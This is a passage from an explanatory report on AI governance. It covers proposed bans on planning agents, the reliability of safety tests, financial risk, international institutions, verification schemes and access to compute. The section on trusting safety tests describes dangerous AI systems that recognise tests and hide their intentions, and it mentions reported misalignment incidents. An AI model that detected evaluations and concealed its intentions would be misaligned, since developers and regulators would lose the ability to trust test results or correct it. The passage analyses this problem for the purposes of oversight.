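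Enforcement raises similar difficulties. Cloud companies could report large training runs, but their records would not show whether a customer was training a long-term planner. Inspectors would need to see the training methods, which developers keep as trade secrets. If one country banned the work, developers could also move it to another.

Society would lose more from the ban now than in 2024, because companies sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and better planning makes them more useful. The ban would apply only above some level of capability, so weaker agents would remain legal, as would systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. It could still prevent medical or scientific advances that only the strongest agents could make. Cohen and colleagues think the risk of human extinction outweighs such losses. Lawmakers who think that risk is remote will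 not agree, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 contains the ban.

### How far to trust a safety test

Probability theory shows why it matters whether an AI system can recognise a test. Suppose that experts think there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. A safe system passes their test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

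(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

If dangerous systems recognise the test and also pass it 95% of the time, the chance that a given system is dangerous stays at 10%, however often the experts repeat the test.

Maike Osborne, the initiative's co-director, asks in a statement for the Future of Life Institute (*Maike Osborne*) whether test results can predict a system's behaviour in use at all if the system can detect when people are testing it. Osborne wants safety claims to include their uncertainty, their assumptions and an expiry date, because developers keep updating their systems. Many companies have promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and Osborne points out that such a promise is only as reliable as the monitoring that detects that level.

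Ordinary tests also have more basic faults. Researchers reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, and found that many had unclear definitions or weak methods, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*. A model can score well on a poor benchmark without deception. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* says that developers learn what evaluators look for, and that commercial pressure encourages them to build models that do well on the test.

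A realistic test could also do damage by accident. If a developer told a model to attack a simulated company's network, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, it could break into a real company's systems while following its instructions. The model would cause harm because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas the dangerous agent in the *Science* article recognises a test and hides its intentions.

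Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of "misalignment incidents", in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. Cotra doubts that outside auditors can yet verify whether a company has its systems under control. There are no settled methods for measuring AI risk, and companies do not make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove false. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety tests. The two companies have still been expanding their work with outside evaluators, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the evaluators' independence and their science.

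Osborne and Barez, the initiative's technical director, are more hopeful in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026). According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, today's instruments cannot show whether AI is slipping out of human control, but better ones offer a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it. Osborne and Barez agree with Cohen that current tests are weak, but disagree about the remedy. Better measurement would make a ban less necessary if it could catch an agent that was hiding its intentions. Nobody has shown that it can, which is a reason to restrict the most capable planning agents until someone does.

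### Sutton on finance

Andrew Sutton's talk was to cover how finance might reduce the risks of AI, and how AI might cause finance to fail. Insurers and banks are used to pricing risks they cannot measure exactly. Robert Trager, of the initiative, had already joined a seminar on AI in finance in March 2024. According to OMFIF's *Getting AI policy in the financial sector right* (2024), a guiding theme of the seminar was that governments' AI policies were often more appearance than commitment.

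The Oxford Martin School's announcement distinguishes sudden disruptions from a slow decline in what the financial system does. A sudden disruption could begin in the markets if many funds rely on similar AI models, which may react to bad news in the same way and sell at the same time. Falling prices could then set off more selling before anyone had time to intervene. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that AI lets private firms act faster than human supervisors can, and recommends that supervisors use AI connected directly to the firms' systems.

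A slow failure is more likely in lending. If several banks used models with the same flaw, they could misjudge the same kinds of borrower for years and discover the losses at the same time. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* lists the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions as one concern, because faults in models or data could spread to institutions that the whole system depends on.

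Payments are vulnerable to attack. World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* points out that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while the defenders must protect everything. Banks also share much of their infrastructure, so a successful attack on a common supplier could stop payments at many of them. Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 finance ministers about the growing autonomy and "threat capabilities" of frontier models.

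The announcement also lists insurance, the pricing of risk and the allocation of capital as ways to influence how companies build and adopt AI. For example, if an AI company has a 2% chance each year of facing a £50 million claim, an insurer has to charge at least £1 million a year to cover the average cost. A safeguard that halves the chance of a claim would let the insurer cut the annual premium by £500,000, and the company would save money if the safeguard cost less than that each year. A bank could offer a safer company a lower interest rate or make outside testing a condition of a loan. Investors could refuse to fund a developer that has no plan for controlling its models.

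This works only if the insurer can tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk, and current safety tests may not be good enough. Insurers also rely on claims arriving separately. If thousands of businesses used the same faulty model, their claims could arrive together and bankrupt the insurer.

Very large disasters are harder still to insure. A company worth £10 billion that causes £100 billion of damage can lose only the £10 billion, so it has little reason to buy cover for the rest unless the law requires it. Insurers also charge only for harm that their customers would have to pay for, so where courts do not hold developers liable for what their models do, a developer gets no discount for making its model safer.

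## International institutions and competition between states

National courts and regulators have authority only over companies in their jurisdiction, but AI developers can train and sell models in many countries. On 27 November 2024 the initiative held a panel on what international bodies could add to national regulation. Juraj Čorba, a Slovak official who chairs the OECD's working party on AI governance, gave a speech. Trager then chaired a discussion with Čorba, Marta Ziosi, Henry de Zoete and Sam Daws, a senior adviser to the initiative.

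The Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Allure and limits of global governance of AI* (2024), lists four questions for the panel: what the UN can realistically achieve, whether rival blocs will form, how far science can guide policy, and what purpose the OECD serves. It does not include the panel's answers.

### The panel's questions in late 2026

Two months before the panel, UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it, they committed to letting UN norms and existing agreements guide new technologies, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. The compact led to a 2025 UN resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026).

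The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked help for countries with less AI capacity as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent only a working-level official. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, when the UN will also review the compact. The UN has shown that it can convene and inform governments, but it has not yet shown that it can bind them.

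Rival blocs have started to form. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. No Western countries and few African ones joined. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts thought the Chinese organisation was mostly for show and could not see what Pax Silica offered its members. Some cooperation between the blocs continues. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026, although Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the American delegate there said his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI.

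The UN's scientific panel of 40 experts published its first report in July 2026. The panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The OECD's work is more technical. It runs a framework through which AI companies report how they manage risk, and it has a standard way of classifying AI incidents. The G7 countries, which started the reporting framework, updated it in May 2026, but their leaders did not mention it at their summit the next month.

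### The EU's code of practice

The panel's last question was how universities can contribute. Ziosi, for example, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice and worked on how developers should identify and assess risks, including through tests.

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover all such models, while the chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable. Developers who sign that chapter agree to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to report serious incidents. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

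The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes the code will become an international standard. This is plausible, because a company that has built these procedures for Europe may find it cheaper to use them everywhere. The code has more force than the UN compact because the European Commission can fine developers who break the underlying law. But the code gives Europe little control over models that companies don't sell there.

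### Morse on historical analogies

People who propose new international bodies for AI often model them on existing ones. The political scientist Julia Morse discussed this practice in a talk on 30 April 2025. The video has no transcript, but according to the abstract published by the Oxford Martin School, her thesis was that each existing body arose from particular political opportunities and constraints, many of which fit AI badly. Morse also promised a framework for deciding if, when and how to borrow from these bodies, but the abstract does not describe it. Two of her examples, nuclear inspection and climate science, are good tests of the thesis.

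The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military use (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples, and install seals and cameras.

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*, he wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development look legitimate and shape the new world order. Countries without the bomb had a reason to accept inspections because they got help with nuclear power in return. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Inspectors could also measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material.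 The fissile form makes up 3–5% of the uranium in most power reactor fuel, while a bomb needs about 90%.

Some of this is true of AI. Few companies make advanced chips, so the United States and its allies could offer chips in return for inspections. But a hospital and an army can use the same model, and no measurement separates the two uses as clearly as enrichment levels do for uranium. Deciding which countries to inspect is a bigger problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that exempted the leading powers in the same way would leave out the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

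The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent, because the Americans and Soviets agreed to inspect each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that nuclear history can inform AI policy even though critics often object to the comparison. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) thought it was too soon to tell whether the most feasible nuclear model for AI would be limiting its spread, verifying an agreement or creating an international monopoly.

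The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed published studies since 1988 and does no research of its own. Its scientists usually take five to seven years over a review, and governments approve the main summary line by line. This process is slow, but it makes the findings hard for a government to disown. The IPCC could work this way because most climate research was public and a report stayed useful for years. Governments also preferred a panel they could supervise to independent scientists who might push them to act.

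The UN's AI panel has followed the IPCC in not prescribing policy, but AI developers keep much of the evidence it needs private. AI also changes too fast for a six-year reporting cycle like the IPCC's, so the panel reports every year, with shorter briefs in between. The panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would grow more than 1,200-fold in six years.

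Morse's thesis is stronger for the IAEA than for the IPCC. Governments give up very little by adopting a scientific panel, so they can do it without the political bargain that inspections require.

Morse's research suggests another model, the Financial Action Task Force, which is the subject of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. The task force publicly names countries with weak rules against terrorist financing. Banks become wary of those countries, which gives their governments a reason to change the law. An AI version would need chip sellers, cloud companies or investors to react in the same way. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Trager co-wrote, starts with tasks instead of a precedent. It first identifies which tasks need international action, such as setting safety standards, and then considers which kind of body could do them.

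### Ding on the spread of technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the belief that whoever invents the best AI system will dominate the world, which makes governments that hold it unlikely to accept limits on AI. He discussed his book on the subject in Oxford on 26 November 2024 with Trager, Ben Garfinkel and Kayla Blomquist (GovAI, *Book Talk*, 2024). UCLA Burkle Center's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the transcript of an online talk he gave about the book a month earlier, sets out his argument.

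Ding thinks the benefits of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, go mainly to the countries that are best at diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. These technologies keep improving, have uses across the economy and need further inventions in each industry that adopts them, and their benefits take decades to arrive. Ding thinks the usual theory is wrong for such technologies. In that theory, a country becomes the richest power by inventing something and earning high profits until rivals catch up, like a company with a new product.

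Ding's main case is the United States before the First World War. Germany had better scientists and was quicker to set up industrial research laboratories, yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. Ding credits machine tools from the mid-19th century, which let American factories make standard, interchangeable parts. Other countries had similar inventions, and several sent teams to study the American factories. The visitors reported that the Americans had an advantage because they used special machinery in almost every industry. Electricity doesn't explain the change, because its large effects on productivity began only after 1914.

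Skills explain much of the difference. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers and gave them more time in workshops than German schools did. Engineers who shared a standard training could carry methods from one industry to another. Japan, by contrast, had the strong new industries that matter in the usual theory, but it did not overtake the United States because it was slower to adopt computers across its economy. Its education ministry tried to build a few centres of excellence in software engineering, while American universities adapted on their own. The book also covers Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution.

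Ding concluded that the United States was better placed than China to benefit from AI. China scored well on innovation but only moderately on diffusion, and its advances were slow to spread from the big coastal cities to inland provinces. Ding criticised American policy for trying to keep technology from leaking out instead of helping more businesses use it. The CHIPS and Science Act, for example, paid for chip factories more readily than for technical training. He also warned that a chokehold on AI might last only four or five years, since many models were open and Chinese ones were not far behind.

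The theory is about long-term economic growth. Ding told the UCLA audience that a government mainly concerned with military power or secure supplies might need a different strategy. He does not explain why some countries build better training systems than others.

Very capable AI might still reward whoever leads. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues point out that a frontier model costs a great deal to train but little to supply to each extra customer, which favours a few large sellers. Those sellers can spend their profits on the next model. If AI also speeds up AI research, their lead could grow further, and governments might stop companies from releasing the strongest models abroad.

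The dispute depends on how much of this work AI can do itself. In Ding's mechanism, human engineers must adapt a technology to each industry. If AI agents can do that, a shortage of engineers will hold a country back less, but access to the best agents will matter more. A lead of four or five years might then become permanent. But according to the experts Tanner and colleagues heard, Chinese policy now emphasises diffusion at home, and some companies abroad use Chinese models where American ones are too expensive or unavailable. Both trends suggest that a country can gain influence without the best model.

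### The AI for Good panel in Geneva

On 10 July 2025, at the UN's AI for Good summit, Trager asked four panellists what most prevents governments from turning AI principles into practice. Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance* (2025) has the transcript.

George Papandreou, the former prime minister of Greece, blamed tension between countries and the power of technology companies, which he said dislike regulation. Artemis Seaford, who works on safety at a Silicon Valley start-up, said most companies do want regulation but struggle with rules that are unpredictable or conflict across borders. For known problems such as deepfakes, she wanted the law to specify which company is responsible, from the chipmaker to the final customer. For uncertain dangers, she wanted bodies that share information with industry and revise the rules as they learn.

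Xue Lan, a governance scholar and dean, said regulators often assume that companies understand the risks of their products, but companies had told his researchers, "We don't know either." He called AI safety a "safe zone" in which countries could cooperate despite their other disputes, and said China did not want a geopolitical contest. China's decision to build a separate organisation makes a common set of rules less likely, though it does not disprove his claim about China's intentions.

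Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that governments that disagree use scientific evidence as a common language. As an example, she cited her research showing that AI agents could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. She expected this ability to help attackers more than defenders in the near future, and wanted developers to build systems with security guarantees from the start.

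The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it placed three safety panels in the summit's main programme. It does not name them, but this panel was probably one. The panel opened the summit's AI Governance Dialogue, and the ITU, which runs the summit, thanked Trager's team for helping to organise the dialogue. The 2026 summit covered the security and testing of AI agents, but no session by the initiative is known.

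### Verification between states

Even countries that want to cooperate need to know whether the others are cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could find out. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties may have to cover secret military uses.

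| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting an emergency in a data centre and responding | No | Maybe |
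| Regulate data centres | Rules for training and running models | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Limits on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Suppose two rival countries agree not to train models on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. A cloud company's records would not show whether either had broken the agreement. Under the scheme in the report, chips or network equipment in each country's data centres would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of training data. The code would not reveal the data, but different data would produce a different code.

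Each country would later send its data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes and search it for the forbidden sequences. The rival would learn only whether the country had kept its promise.

Some leading chips already offer the confidential computing this requires. Where chips lack it, engineers could put the equipment in the network instead, perhaps after only several months of work, although the cost at scale is unknown. Neither method would reveal a secret data centre, so countries would still need satellite images and spies. The neutral centre would hold both sides' secrets, so it would also have to keep out the best state hackers. Weapons are harder still to check, because they move around and armies do not want rivals to examine them.

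The idea has reached the UN, whose Scientific Advisory Board wrote a brief on verifying frontier AI, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. But no neutral data centre of this kind is known to exist.

### A plan for the AI summits

Countries also need somewhere to negotiate. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the early summits with concrete results. In Seoul in 2024, for example, companies promised to present risk management plans at the next summit, in Paris.

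The initiative's January 2025 memo proposed two tracks for the annual AI summits. Only the leading companies and countries with strong AI industries would join the track on advanced AI, while more countries could join the public-interest track. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, with help from a small semi-permanent staff, and technical meetings would take place between summits.

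A smaller group might agree more quickly, but it would leave most countries out of decisions about systems that could harm them. The memo proposes to address this by reviewing the membership criteria periodically and keeping regular contact with the UN, which would give the excluded countries information but no vote.

Governments have adopted little of the plan. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series had grown and that hosts had been announced through 2028, but that the host still set the agenda and the secretariat was improvised. They repeated the call for two tracks.

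### Access to frontier AI

The *Blueprint* is for countries such as France, Canada and Japan, which have AI talent but cannot afford to stay at the frontier alone. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers". If these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off or change the terms, but their economies and armies may fall behind without those models. The memo proposes pooling compute, data and researchers in a joint project, with CERN and Airbus as precedents.

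Cost is a serious obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. The EU's existing commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for roughly one such cluster. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers have ties outside the United States and China, but this includes people born elsewhere who now work in the United States, many of whom might not move back.

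The project would still need American chips, so the US government could obstruct it. If being a few months behind the leaders is as damaging as the memo claims, a joint project that ended up a few months behind would solve only part of the problem. But it would give its members a model that no foreign government could switch off.

That danger became real in June 2026, when American officials told Anthropic that it needed licences to offer its two strongest models to foreigners, wherever they were. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models. The US government later lifted some of the restrictions.

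The next month, Trager and the engineer Amro Awad briefed MPs in Westminster. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports their estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own management software. If they or their governments withdrew access, the servers could be useless even though they are in Britain.

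The researchers recommended that Britain take control of enough compute for critical national functions and join Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in a project like the one in the *Blueprint*. Computer Weekly reported that the House of Commons science committee published a similar warning a day after the briefing, citing the Anthropic case as evidence. The briefing probably came too late to influence the committee's report.

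Researchers at the University of Surrey suggest that governments should negotiate guarantees of access with each other and that mid-sized countries should invest only in AI they can afford. This would cost much less than building a frontier model, but Britain would have to trust the United States to keep its word in a crisis.
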